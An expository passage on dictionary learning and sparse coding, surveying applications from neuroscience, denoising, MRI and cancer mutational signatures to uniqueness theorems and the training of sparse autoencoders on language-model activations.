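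Olshausen and Field compared these atoms with published measurements of simple cells. The average atom responded to a band of spatial frequencies 1.1 octaves wide (an octave is a doubling) and was 1.3 times as long as it was wide. Simple cells average about 1.5 octaves and are about twice as long as they are wide, so the atoms were somewhat more narrowly tuned and stubbier. The pattern an atom adds to a picture can differ from the pattern that activates it, so they also mapped each atom's response to single spots of light, as a physiologist would, and found that the two patterns were very similar.

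A separate test used artificial images built from single pixels, gratings, or overlapping edge-like patterns called Gabor functions. Starting from random atoms, the algorithm recovered these components in all three cases. It can therefore find sparse components, at least in simple data that contain them.

The match with the cortex shows that two goals, preserving information and using few active units, are enough to produce receptive fields like those of simple cells, but not that the cortex learns this way. Olshausen and Field noted that several other algorithms built on similar principles might give the same result. Their algorithm also did not explain why some simple cells prefer one direction of motion, or how the highly non-linear cells later in the visual pathway behave.

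### Removing noise from photographs

Engineers can test a denoising method by adding noise to a clean photograph, removing it again and comparing the result with the original. They usually report the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error per pixel and 255 is the brightest possible value. Each extra decibel means about a fifth less squared error.

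A few atoms can reproduce an edge or a patch of cloth but not random noise, which has no structure for them to capture. Elad and Aharon (2006) used this difference to remove noise from images in *Image Denoising Via Sparse and Redundant Representations Over Learned Dictionaries*. They coded overlapping patches of 8 by 8 pixels with a dictionary of 256 atoms, using orthogonal matching pursuit, and stopped adding atoms once the remaining error was about as large as the noise. Most pixels belong to 64 patches, so the method averages the 64 estimates and mixes in a little of the noisy original. The codes averaged about three atoms per patch at one noise level and about one at another.

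They tried three dictionaries: a fixed set of cosine waves, atoms that K-SVD learned from 100,000 patches of unrelated clean photographs, and atoms that K-SVD learned from the noisy picture itself. They compared these mainly with a wavelet method that Portilla and colleagues published in 2003, using the same test pictures and noise levels.

| Method | Average PSNR, strongest noise left out |
|---|---|
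| Fixed cosine atoms | 34.45 dB |
| Atoms learned from other photographs | about the same |
| Wavelet method of Portilla and colleagues | 34.62 dB |
| Atoms learned from the noisy picture | 34.86 dB |

The best dictionary beat the rival by 0.24 dB, which is about 5% less squared error, but it did worse at the strongest noise levels. Learning clearly helped on "Barbara", a standard test picture full of fine texture, where the atoms could adapt to that texture.

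PSNR is an excellent test of a denoising method, but it hardly distinguishes between very different sets of atoms, which matters to anyone who wants to interpret them. The cosine waves in the first row were not learned from data, yet they came within 0.41 dB of the best dictionary. Changing the number of atoms from 64 to 512 made even less difference, at most 0.16 dB on one test picture.

### MRI scans from fewer measurements

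A magnetic resonance scanner measures the strength of wave patterns across the body, one group after another, and a computer converts these measurements into an image. Taking fewer measurements shortens the scan, but a simple conversion then produces false patterns called aliasing. Compressed sensing avoids much of this by searching for an image that agrees with the measurements and is sparse, traditionally in a fixed dictionary such as wavelets.

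Ravishankar (2011) learned the dictionary from the scan itself in *Magnetic resonance image reconstruction from highly undersampled K-Space data using dictionary learning*, a thesis supervised by Yoram Bresler. The method alternates between two steps. The first learns atoms from overlapping patches of the current image and rebuilds the patches from them, which removes much of the aliasing and noise. The second converts the image back into wave measurements, restores the values that the scanner recorded, and keeps the new estimates for the rest.

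In experiments on several parts of the body, the error was 4 to 18 dB lower than with earlier compressed sensing (a squared error 2.5 to 63 times smaller). The method also worked with twice as much undersampling. Combining dictionaries for several patch sizes lowered the error by up to another 1.4 dB and needed less computation. These gains are far larger than those in denoising, probably because the dictionary has to fill in information that the scanner never collected.

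### Mutational signatures in cancer

Denoising and MRI reconstruction test what the atoms produce together. Cancer genomics offers a way to test atoms one at a time.

Cells accumulate mutations from several causes, such as sunlight, tobacco smoke and faulty DNA repair, and each cause favours some kinds of mutation over others. For changes to a single letter of DNA, geneticists distinguish six types of substitution and subdivide each by the letters on either side. Each neighbour can be any of four letters, so there are $6 \times 4 \times 4 = 96$ classes, and a tumour's mutations can be summarised as a list of 96 counts. Suppose one cause produced 3,000 of a tumour's mutations and another produced 1,000. The expected count in each class is then 3,000 times the fraction of the first cause's mutations that fall in that class, plus 1,000 times the corresponding fraction for the second. Each cause's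 list of 96 fractions, which geneticists call a mutational signature, is an atom, and 3,000 and 1,000 are the weights.

Researchers extract signatures with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) because neither shares nor counts can be negative. In 2012 *Mutational Processes Molding the Genomes of 21 Breast Cancers* reported five signatures. *Signatures of mutational processes in human cancer* (Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues, 2013) reported more than 20, from 4,938,362 mutations in 7,042 cancers. In 2020 *The repertoire of mutational signatures in human cancer* reported 49 signatures of single-letter changes and 32 of other kinds, from nearly 85 million mutations. By January 2025, according to *Investigating the origins of the mutational signatures in cancer*, the total was almost 200, including at least 99 for single-letter changes.

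Part of this growth comes from new kinds of data. The reference catalogue, COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures* (2026), now covers six kinds of alteration, including large rearrangements of chromosomes and changes to RNA. Larger datasets also change older signatures, as when COSMIC split signature 17 into 17a and 17b. Geneticists had to ask whether the two halves had different causes, and an analyst faces the same question when an atom splits in a larger dictionary.

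Geneticists can answer it in several ways, the simplest of which is to check whether a signature recurs in other patients. COSMIC's *Human Cancer Signatures* describes extracting most of the reference set from 2,780 whole genomes, then checking it on 1,865 more and on 19,184 exomes (the parts of a genome that code for proteins). This guards against patterns peculiar to one dataset, but an error that every laboratory makes would also recur. COSMIC therefore marks signatures that may be artefacts of sequencing or analysis.

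A stronger test is to compare a signature with data the factorisation did not use, such as a patient's exposures, treatments or inherited mutations. Everall, Tapinos and colleagues did this in *Comprehensive repertoire of the chromosomal alteration and mutational signatures* (2026), using whole genomes from 10,983 patients across 16 types of cancer. They extracted 134 signatures, 26 of them new to COSMIC. In colorectal cancer, one signature was much more active in patients treated with oxaliplatin, and another in tumours that had lost the repair gene *MSH6*. Other signatures matched exposure to ultraviolet light and smoking.

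The same comparisons can count against a proposed cause. Everall and colleagues found no link between signatures 17a and 17b and the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil, contrary to some earlier reports. Two other signatures appeared to be associated with the drug in breast cancer, but both are typical of faulty DNA repair, and 67% of the treated patients had lost at least one copy of the repair gene *MLH1*, compared with 28% of all the breast cancer patients. The loss of *MLH1* probably explains the association. So even with detailed medical records, an atom may correlate with a plausible cause for some other reason. Researchers can settle some of these cases by exposing cells or animals to one suspected mutagen and recording the damage. COSMIC now keeps a separate collection of signatures from such experiments.

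The catalogue still has gaps. Many signatures have no known cause, and AZoLifeSciences' *Researchers Reveal Overlooked Colorectal Cancer DNA Repair Breakdown Fingerprint* (2026) reports that a team led by Mariya Kazachkova and Ludmil Alexandrov has validated a colorectal signature that earlier work had missed. Everall and colleagues also warn that signatures become harder to fit to new data as the catalogue grows. The single-letter catalogue is now overcomplete, with at least 99 signatures for 96 classes, so a new tumour's counts no longer always determine which processes were at work.

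### Separating sounds

Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues (2013), in *Deciphering Signatures of Mutational Processes Operative in Human Cancer*, describe signature extraction as blind source separation. The standard example is a recording of several instruments playing at once. A spectrogram shows how much energy the recording contains at each frequency and moment. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates the spectrogram as a sum of a few spectra, each multiplied by a curve that shows when it is loud. Each spectrum and its curve form a component, which might be one piano note. An editor can turn a component back into sound and listen to it.

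Burred and Cella (2025), in *Audible Networks*, write that NMF was the predominant machine-learning method for separating sounds until about 2015, and that deep networks have been the best since then. The networks work especially well when trained on large collections of perfectly separated recordings, because the correct output is then known. NMF needs no such collection, but nothing ensures that it will divide a song into the instruments a listener wants.

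Burred and Cella still prefer NMF-like methods for composers who want to take a sound apart and change the pieces. They use a non-negative autoencoder, a network whose weights and outputs cannot fall below zero, and test it on a mixture of repeated trumpet notes at two pitches and bursts of noise. With three units in its innermost layer, the network recovered the three loudness curves. The next layer, with nine units, was less tidy, since some of its spectra were near-duplicates and both trumpet sounds used one of them. They also decided against a sparsity penalty for this simple network because it makes sounds that overlap in time harder to represent, and many musical recordings do not fit the assumption of sparsity.

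### Components of brain recordings

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains many neurons, so its signal may mix several kinds of response. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, used NMF to separate these responses in recordings from four people who had each looked at 10,000 photographs. They studied three visual pathways, the ventral, dorsal and lateral streams. Neuroscientists associate the ventral stream with recognising objects, the dorsal stream with visually guided action, and the lateral stream with motion and social information.

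Marvi and colleagues used a version of NMF that favours sparse solutions. They gave it only the voxels' responses to the photographs, without labels or voxel locations. Results vary with the random start, so they ran it 50 times for each person, looking for 20 components each time, and discarded components that did not recur. They then kept the components that were most consistent across the four people on 1,000 photographs that all four had seen. Using between 10 and 30 components gave similar results.

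They named each component by looking at the photographs that produced its strongest and weakest responses. To test the names, they asked people online to rate how prominent faces, food and so on were in the 1,000 photographs, and correlated the ratings with the components' responses.

| Pathway | Component and its correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Ventral | faces 0.80, bodies 0.70, scenes 0.63, food 0.60, text 0.44 |
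| Lateral | implied motion 0.66, group interactions 0.45, hand actions 0.45, spaces within reach 0.31, scenes 0.30 |
| Dorsal | implied motion 0.43, scenes 0.39 |

The face component is convincing, partly because neuroscientists already knew from other experiments that parts of the ventral stream respond selectively to faces. The weaker labels need more caution. "Spaces within reach", with a correlation of 0.31, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in its component's response. The ratings also covered the same photographs that had suggested the names, which makes the test easier to pass. Still, this kind of analysis can reveal things nobody had set out to test. Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher first found the food component in the ventral stream in 2022, using a similar decomposition.

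The components also changed how closely image-recognition networks appeared to resemble each pathway. Marvi and colleagues first predicted voxel responses from the activations of AlexNet, an image classifier, and got similar scores for all three pathways, with 0.18 for the ventral and lateral streams and 0.23 for the dorsal. They then measured whether the network and the brain grouped the same photographs under the same dominant component. The ventral stream scored 0.19 and the other two about 0.05. The results can differ because linear prediction can combine a network's units in any way that improves the fit, so it ignores the particular directions the network uses to represent images, while the component comparison depends on them.

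### Word vectors and word senses

Of these cases, word vectors are the most similar to a language model's activations, because a learning algorithm produces them. Each word gets a list of a few hundred numbers, chosen so that words appearing in similar contexts have similar lists. As with the residual stream, individual coordinates usually mean little.

Faruqui and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, learned dictionaries for several sets of word vectors and replaced each vector with a longer, sparse code. To test whether the new coordinates were easier to interpret, they showed people five words, four that scored high on one coordinate and one that did not, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People were right 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse codes, compared with 20% for guessing. The test covers only the highest-scoring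 words on each coordinate, and the coordinate's meaning may be less clear for words that score lower.

Arora and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate meanings would have had. To test this, they chose pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with a single made-up word throughout the text, and trained new vectors. The made-up word's vector was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors, and the rarer word kept more weight than its frequency alone would suggest. This is a strong test because the experimenters knew the made-up word's two meanings in advance.

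They then learned about 2,000 atoms and allowed each word to use at most five. For "tie", separate atoms corresponded to clothing, sports results and electrical wiring, among others. They tested the atoms on 200 ambiguous words with a total of 704 dictionary senses. The task was to pick each word's true senses from a list that also contained senses of other words. The method did roughly as well as non-native speakers of English and worse than native speakers. Dictionary editors disagree about where one sense ends and the next begins, so this test is less exact than comparison with a clean photograph, but the dictionary senses are independent of the vectors.

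### Where trained networks took over

Deep networks have overtaken dictionary learning mainly on tasks where the output is what matters and the networks can be trained on correct examples. This happened in sound separation and, during the 2010s, in image denoising, where networks can learn from a practically unlimited supply of paired clean and noisy images. In language processing, models that compute a new vector for each word in its context have largely replaced fixed word vectors.

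In MRI, the move to neural networks partly continued the earlier work on dictionaries. *Image Reconstruction* (Ravishankar, Ye and Fessler, 2019) traces the field from simple analytical formulas through sparsity to methods that learn from data. A 2017 method by Ravishankar, Chun and Fessler turned the iterations of dictionary-based reconstruction into the layers of a network. Each layer transforms the image patches, applies a threshold, rebuilds the patches from a dictionary and corrects the image using the scanner's measurements. Training adjusts the transforms, thresholds and dictionaries to minimise the final error, much as LISTA trains the steps of ISTA.

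Factorisation is still used where people want the components themselves. Geneticists want to know what caused a tumour's mutations, and a network that only reproduced the 96 mutation counts would not help them. Similarly, neuroscientists want to know what a brain region responds to, and composers want separate pieces of a sound to edit.

Interpretability researchers also want the components, but they lack the geneticists' means of checking them. They can compare a reconstructed activation with the original, as an engineer compares a denoised picture with the clean one, but fixed cosine waves did almost as well as the best learned atoms on that kind of test. Geneticists can check a signature against a known exposure, such as tobacco smoke or oxaliplatin. To check an atom the same way, interpretability researchers would need to know independently which features the network uses, and they have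 no such record for a network's activations.

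## When the true components can be recovered: the theorems

Researchers with no independent record of a network's features can still ask whether the data allow more than one answer. They can ask whether an item could have two equally sparse codes under a known dictionary, and whether two different dictionaries could have produced the same items when only the items are known.

### Is the sparse code unique?

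When the dictionary is known, whether the true components can be recovered depends on the dictionary's spark. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) defines the spark as the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero even though the weights are not all zero.

Suppose two different codes reproduce the same item. Subtracting one code from the other gives weights that produce the zero vector, so the number of non-zero weights in the difference is at least the spark. But if each code had fewer than spark/2 non-zero weights, the difference would have fewer non-zero weights than the spark. So an item has at most one code with fewer than spark/2 non-zero weights, and that code is the sparsest.

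In the three-atom example, any two atoms are linearly independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3 and only codes with a single atom are guaranteed to be unique. The codes $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0.25, 0, 1.25)$ both produce the item $(1, 1)$, and their difference, $(0.75, 1, -1.25)$, uses all three atoms.

Computing the spark is at least as hard as solving the L0 problem. The coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length atoms, is much easier to compute and gives a lower limit on the spark. To see why, take $p$ dependent atoms and the weights that make them cancel. The atom with the largest weight has to be cancelled by the other $p - 1$. None of them has a larger weight, and each overlaps with it by at most $\mu$, so $(p-1)\mu \ge 1$. The spark is therefore at least $1 + 1/\mu$, and a code with $k$ non-zero weights is the unique sparsest one if

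$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

The inner products in the three-atom example are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so $\mu = 0.8$ and the bound is 1.125. Again, the guarantee covers only $k = 1$.

The same bound guarantees that orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit find the code. To see why for orthogonal matching pursuit, let $w$ be the largest weight in the true code. The atom with that weight has an inner product of at least $w(1 - (k-1)\mu)$ with the item, because each of the other $k-1$ atoms can reduce it by at most $w\mu$. An atom outside the code has an inner product of at most $wk\mu$. The algorithm must select a correct atom if the first number exceeds the second, which rearranges to the bound above. The same argument applies to each later selection.

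The bound is very strict for large dictionaries. Coherence can't fall below $\sqrt{(m-d)/(d(m-1))}$ for $m$ atoms in $d$ dimensions. With 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, a realistic size for a sparse autoencoder, this minimum is about 0.015, and even a dictionary that reached it would have a guarantee only up to $k = 33$. Learned dictionaries have much higher coherence. A single pair of atoms with an inner product of one third or more reduces the guarantee to $k = 1$.

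### Typical items and noisy items

The coherence bound guarantees recovery even for the worst possible item, but most items are much easier to recover. Bruckstein and colleagues drew a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, so the bound guarantees recovery only for $k = 1$. Its spark was 101, so codes with up to 50 atoms are unique. Both pursuit methods recovered randomly generated sparse codes for every $k$ from 1 to 26.

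For large random dictionaries with many more atoms than dimensions, basis pursuit almost always succeeds when $k$ is below about $d/(2\ln(m/d))$ and almost always fails above it. For the autoencoder size above, this formula gives several hundred atoms instead of 33. But it applies to random atoms, and basis pursuit may do much worse on a trained dictionary with clusters of similar atoms.

Candès and Tao's restricted isometry property applies to sets of more than two atoms. It requires the atoms in every small set to be nearly perpendicular, so that an item has almost the same length as the code that produces it. If the item's squared length is within 41% of the code's for every code with up to $2k$ non-zero weights, basis pursuit recovers every code with up to $k$. The condition covers $2k$ weights because two codes with $k$ non-zero weights each can use up to $2k$ atoms between them. If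 their difference can't shrink to zero, they can't produce the same item. Random dictionaries have this property with high probability, but checking a particular learned dictionary directly would mean examining every set of $2k$ atoms.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the three-atom example, the code that subtracts the slanted atom from the north atom has length 1.41, but the vector it produces has length 0.63, which is 55% shorter. The dictionary therefore fails the restricted isometry test for $k = 1$, even though the coherence bound guarantees recovery for that $k$.

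Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, point out that finding sparse codes from noisy data is unstable in general, unless the codes are sparse enough and the dictionary is favourable. When the noise has length at most $\delta$, a theorem given by Bruckstein and colleagues allows a squared error in the code of up to $4\delta^2/(1 - \mu(2k-1))$. For one-atom codes in our example this is $20\delta^2$, which allows an error of about $4.5\delta$. Their condition for orthogonal matching pursuit to select the right atom requires, in the same example, noise shorter than a tenth of the true weight.

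### Is the dictionary unique?

At best, we can recover the dictionary up to the order and scale of its atoms, because we can always reorder the atoms along with their weights, or multiply an atom by a constant and divide its weights by the same constant, without changing the data they produce.

We can see geometrically how the data could determine the atoms. Suppose every item uses two atoms, and any four atoms are linearly independent. Items made from atoms 1 and 2 lie on one plane, items made from atoms 1 and 3 lie on another, and the two planes meet along the line of atom 1. So we can find the atoms if we can find the planes. Two items always lie on some plane through the origin, but a third is unlikely to lie on the same plane by chance.

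In 2006 Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein turned this idea into a uniqueness theorem. It requires at least $k+1$ items for every set of $k$ atoms, weights varied enough to rule out coincidences, and a spark above $2k$. However, it rules out only rival dictionaries that meet similar conditions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed that restriction. They showed that, given enough suitable items, *any* dictionary that reproduces them perfectly using $k$ atoms per item is the true one, whichever algorithm found it.

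Hillar and Sommer's theorem assumes a very large amount of data. With randomly drawn weights, it uses $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ items, which is about 3 billion billion for $m = 256$ atoms and $k = 10$. They note that computer experiments suggest far fewer items are enough, but the theorem does not show how many.

The earlier theorems also assumed exact data. Garfinkle and Hillar (2019), in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, extended the theory to noisy data and showed that some or all of the original atoms can be recovered even if the spark condition fails or the analyst overestimates the size of the dictionary. The result about overestimation matters for neural networks because nobody knows the right dictionary size for them.

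### Finding the dictionary efficiently

A unique dictionary is of little use if no algorithm can find it in a reasonable time. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, gave what they believed was the first efficient algorithm proven to recover the dictionary. They assumed noiseless data, a square dictionary (as many atoms as dimensions) whose atoms are linearly independent, and codes in which each weight is non-zero independently with the same small probability.

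The method works with the rows of the data matrix instead of with individual items. The matrix of codes has one row per atom, listing that atom's weight in every item. When the dictionary is square, each of these rows is a weighted sum of the data rows. They are also the sparsest such sums, because different atoms are active on mostly different items, and mixing two of their rows gives a row that is non-zero almost wherever either was. One can therefore find the atoms' rows by searching for sparse weighted sums of the data rows, minimizing the L1 norm so that each search is a linear program.

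Spielman and colleagues proved that on the order of $d \log d$ items are enough to make the answer unique, far fewer than the combinatorial counts above. Their algorithm needs on the order of $d^2\log^2 d$ items and works when each item uses at most about $\sqrt d$ atoms.

But assuming a square dictionary rules out superposition. The method needs this assumption because, with more atoms than dimensions, linear combinations of the data's rows can no longer recover every atom's row of codes. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013), by Arora, Ge and Moitra, addresses a case closer to that of neural networks, where there are more atoms than dimensions but the atoms overlap little. It still assumes randomly generated codes.

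Most people use neither of these algorithms. They minimise an L1 objective by alternating steps or gradient descent, for which the theoretical guarantees are weaker. Gribonval and Schnass (2010) showed, again for dictionaries that form a basis, that the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 problem with high probability under suitable random models of the codes. A small change to the true atoms then makes the objective worse. Spielman and colleagues point out that such results do not guarantee that any efficient algorithm will reach the true dictionary from a distant starting point.

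### Spurious minima in sparse autoencoders

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) examines how learning with a sparse autoencoder can go wrong. Its framework also covers transcoders, which read a component's input and predict its output, and crosscoders, which reconstruct activations from several layers or other sources together. The theory assumes that each activation is exactly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a non-negative strength.

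Tang and colleagues simplify the problem mainly by treating each feature as if it appeared alone. The loss then becomes the sum of the autoencoder's reconstruction errors on each feature, weighted by how often the feature appears alone and how strong it is. As long as each feature keeps activating the same latents, this loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is held fixed. They call the whole problem piecewise biconvex because the formula changes whenever a latent starts or stops responding to a feature.

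An autoencoder can reach zero reconstruction loss without finding the features. Suppose the features are the east and north directions, and an autoencoder has four latents pointing northeast, northwest, southwest and southeast. It can reproduce east exactly as 0.71 of northeast plus 0.71 of southeast, and north similarly, without a latent for either feature. This does not contradict Hillar and Sommer, because the rotated latents need two active latents for an item that contains only one feature. A limit of one active latent would exclude this solution. An L1 penalty would favour the true directions, because the penalty for such an item is 1 with them and 1.41 with the rotated latents. The risk is greatest when the autoencoder may use more latents for an item than the item has features.

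Training can also stop at a bad solution with a positive loss. In an example from Tang and colleagues, one latent responds to both east and north, and a second latent is dead (it never activates). The decoder reconstructs both features as $(0.5, 0.5)$, for a total loss of 1. Changing only the decoder can't lower the loss, and changing only the encoder can't lower it unless the first latent stops responding to one of the features. K-SVD can get stuck in the same way, with one merged atom and one unused atom.

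They conclude that such partial minima are pervasive, with one for every achievable way of dividing the features into groups that share latents. But the example depends on giving both features equal weight. If east has more weight in the loss, adjusting the encoder and decoder *together* to turn the latent towards east lowers the loss, so the merged solution is no longer stable. A blend can still be stable under unequal weights if the two directions overlap positively, which is common under superposition.

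The theory also requires features to be extremely rare. Tang and colleagues bound the error of their simplified loss when each feature is active at most one time in $n_f$, where $n_f$ is the number of features, so that on average at most one feature is active at a time. At exactly that rate, the bound is as large as the worst squared error on any input, so it is informative only if features are even rarer. Their own synthetic benchmark has 1,000 features that are each active about 1% of the time, so about ten are active at once.

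Tang and colleagues remove part of the ambiguity by tying some latents to directions known in advance, such as the average activation for a labelled class. This requires labels for those latents.

### What every optimal dictionary must satisfy

Better training would help with spurious minima, but Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, argues that some of the best-known oddities of sparse autoencoders would remain even after perfect training, because the objective favours them.

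Dorrell makes no assumption about how the data arose, but starts from the L1 objective with non-negative weights and derives conditions that any dictionary must meet if no small change can improve it. The main condition for a pair of latents, $a$ and $b$, involves the angle $\theta$ between their atoms. Each item on which $a$ is off gives a ratio, which is $b$'s weight on that item divided by $b$'s average weight over all items. At an optimum, $1 - \cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest of these ratios.

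Most unrelated features easily meet this condition. If, while $a$ is off, $b$ is sometimes off and sometimes at least twice its average, the ratios range from 0 to at least 2, which covers every possible angle. The features need not be statistically independent, as long as each keeps its full range when the other is off.

Hierarchical features fail the condition. Let $a$ be "dog" and $b$ be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so every ratio is zero. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two atoms must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a general "dog" latent and a separate "labrador" latent that adds to it. It does better with one atom that represents a labrador in full, including the general dog component, because one weight incurs a smaller penalty than two.

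This accounts for two patterns that had puzzled users of sparse autoencoders. In feature splitting, a general latent such as "maths" is replaced by "geometry" and "topology" in a larger dictionary. In feature absorption, a latent for words starting with S fails to activate on "short" because a latent for that word activates instead. In both cases, the latents become mutually exclusive, and the objective doesn't penalize that. So when "maths" splits, we can't infer that the network has no general representation of maths. Tang and colleagues also trace absorption to hierarchies, but they treat it as a point where training gets stuck, whereas on Dorrell's account the objective rewards it.

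A larger dictionary does not solve the problem. If two latents are active on the same item, a new latent pointing at that item could replace both with a lower L1 penalty. With enough latents, splitting continues until each ray of data, meaning all the items in one direction from a central point, has its own latent. Dorrell's analysis gives no dictionary size at which splitting stops at the "right" features.

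Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an existing autoencoder trained on layer 8 of the language model GPT-2 small. On the training text, he found no violations in about 14 million pairs drawn from 3,700 sufficiently active latents. Violations appeared when the same autoencoder was applied to other layers, French or German Wikipedia, or computer code. The check could therefore warn an analyst that a dictionary no longer suits the data. Passing it is weaker evidence, because an optimal dictionary of split and absorbed latents also passes.

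The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell tested them only on pairs and on samples of up to 100 latents. They also describe ideal codes under an L1 penalty. Many newer autoencoders have restricted encoders or keep a fixed number of latents active rather than using an L1 penalty, so their optima may differ.

### Assumptions that activations may not meet

Hierarchy also violates an assumption of the classical uniqueness theorems. They require items for every possible set of $k$ atoms, including sets that contain "labrador" but not "dog", and no amount of text will supply items for such sets. Spielman and colleagues assume independent random weights, which are just as implausible for language because topic, grammar and tone constrain one another.

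Exact sparsity is doubtful too. Dorrell cites work on autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 that found latents active on 10 to 50% of inputs, many of them in pairs with opposite atoms. Dorrell shows that the L1 objective produces such a pair when it represents a single quantity that is active more than half the time. Some of what a network stores may therefore be dense, and a sparse method will still return latents for it.

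The assumption of low noise is harder to judge, because for an activation "noise" means everything that the sparse sum leaves out. If a dictionary explains 80% of the variance, the remainder is typically about 45% as long as the activation (measured from the mean). If the activation is a sum of 25 nearly perpendicular atoms with equal weights, each weight is only about 20% of that length, less than half the size of the noise. Random noise of this size would spread thinly over thousands of dimensions and barely affect any one atom. But what an autoencoder leaves out may not be random. Dorrell shows that if an optimal dictionary has an atom for "dog" but none for "labrador", part of the "labrador" direction ends up in the "dog" atom, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

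## Training a sparse autoencoder on a network's activations

Researchers can train a dictionary on a language model's activations and examine what it contains, although no theorem guarantees that the dictionary is the right one. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose encoder computes each code in a single pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls it "an amortized approximation to sparse coding". Amortising here means training an encoder once instead of running a solver on every item, and the codes may be worse as a result.

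### Collecting the activations

The analyst first chooses a model, a layer and a body of text. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used the residual streams of GPT-2 small and of GPT-4 and smaller related models. They chose layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small and a layer five sixths of the way through the GPT-4 models because they wanted layers late enough to hold many features but not yet specialised in predicting the next token. The choice of text matters because an autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature that its training text rarely activates. This probably explains why autoencoders trained on ordinary text tended to lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests.

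The model then processes the text, and each token yields one activation. Activations from the same passage tend to be alike, so *LLM Inference in a Flash!* collects them in a large pool and shuffles it before training. Gao and colleagues also rescale every activation to length one. They believe one of the main effects is that the first tokens of a text count for less in the error. They gave the models only 64 tokens at a time, and suspect this is too short for the most interesting behaviour.

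### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and an autoencoder with $m$ latents, the standard design is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

Each latent has a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which determines what activates it, and a column of $D$, the atom it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The row and the atom can differ. For example, if two atoms are similar, their rows can emphasise their differences, so that one latent can activate without the other. The vector $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a fixed starting point near the middle of the data, and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ sets how strong a match each latent needs before it activates.

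Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

over all the activations. This is the familiar dictionary-learning objective, but gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together instead of alternating between codes and atoms. Rescaling the atoms to length one after each step closes the same loophole as before.

Larger autoencoders need more data. For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as $m^{0.6}$, so ten times as many latents took about four times as many tokens. They did not have enough compute to train their largest autoencoder to convergence.

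### Setting the sparsity

The L1 penalty pulls every weight towards zero, even those of the right latents, just as the lasso gave the slanted atom a weight of 1.9 instead of 2. To measure this shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active on each input and recomputed the best weights for them. In autoencoders trained with L1, the new weights were larger on average.

They avoided the problem with a TopK autoencoder, which keeps the $k$ largest outputs of the encoder and sets the rest to zero:

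$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\bigr).$$

With TopK, the loss is just the reconstruction error, and an analyst can choose $k$ directly instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$. In the experiments, TopK also reconstructed activations better than L1 at equal sparsity, and the gap grew with the number of latents.

TopK gives every token exactly $k$ latents, regardless of how much there is to represent. Suppose the encoder's outputs are 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.2 for one token, and 2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for another. With $k = 2$, TopK discards the first token's 1.5 but keeps the second token's 0.3. BatchTopK keeps the largest outputs across a whole batch. If these two tokens made up the batch, with an average of two latents per token, it would keep 5, 3 and 1.5 for the first and only 2 for the second. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that a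 token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent during training. Outputs above the threshold pass unchanged and the rest become zero. In the example, a threshold of 1 would select the same outputs as BatchTopK. The penalty can count active latents instead of adding up their weights, which avoids shrinkage. But a count changes in jumps, so training has to use an approximate gradient. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes gated autoencoders, which compute two numbers for each latent. One determines whether the latent is active and the other sets its weight, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first.

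Matryoshka autoencoders address a different fault, which is that general latents tend to split into specific ones or fail to fire on inputs that a specific latent covers. The latents form nested groups, for example the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and all 16,000, and each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself. The first 1,000 latents must roughly reconstruct every activation, which favours general features such as "dog", while later latents can add specific ones such as "labrador".

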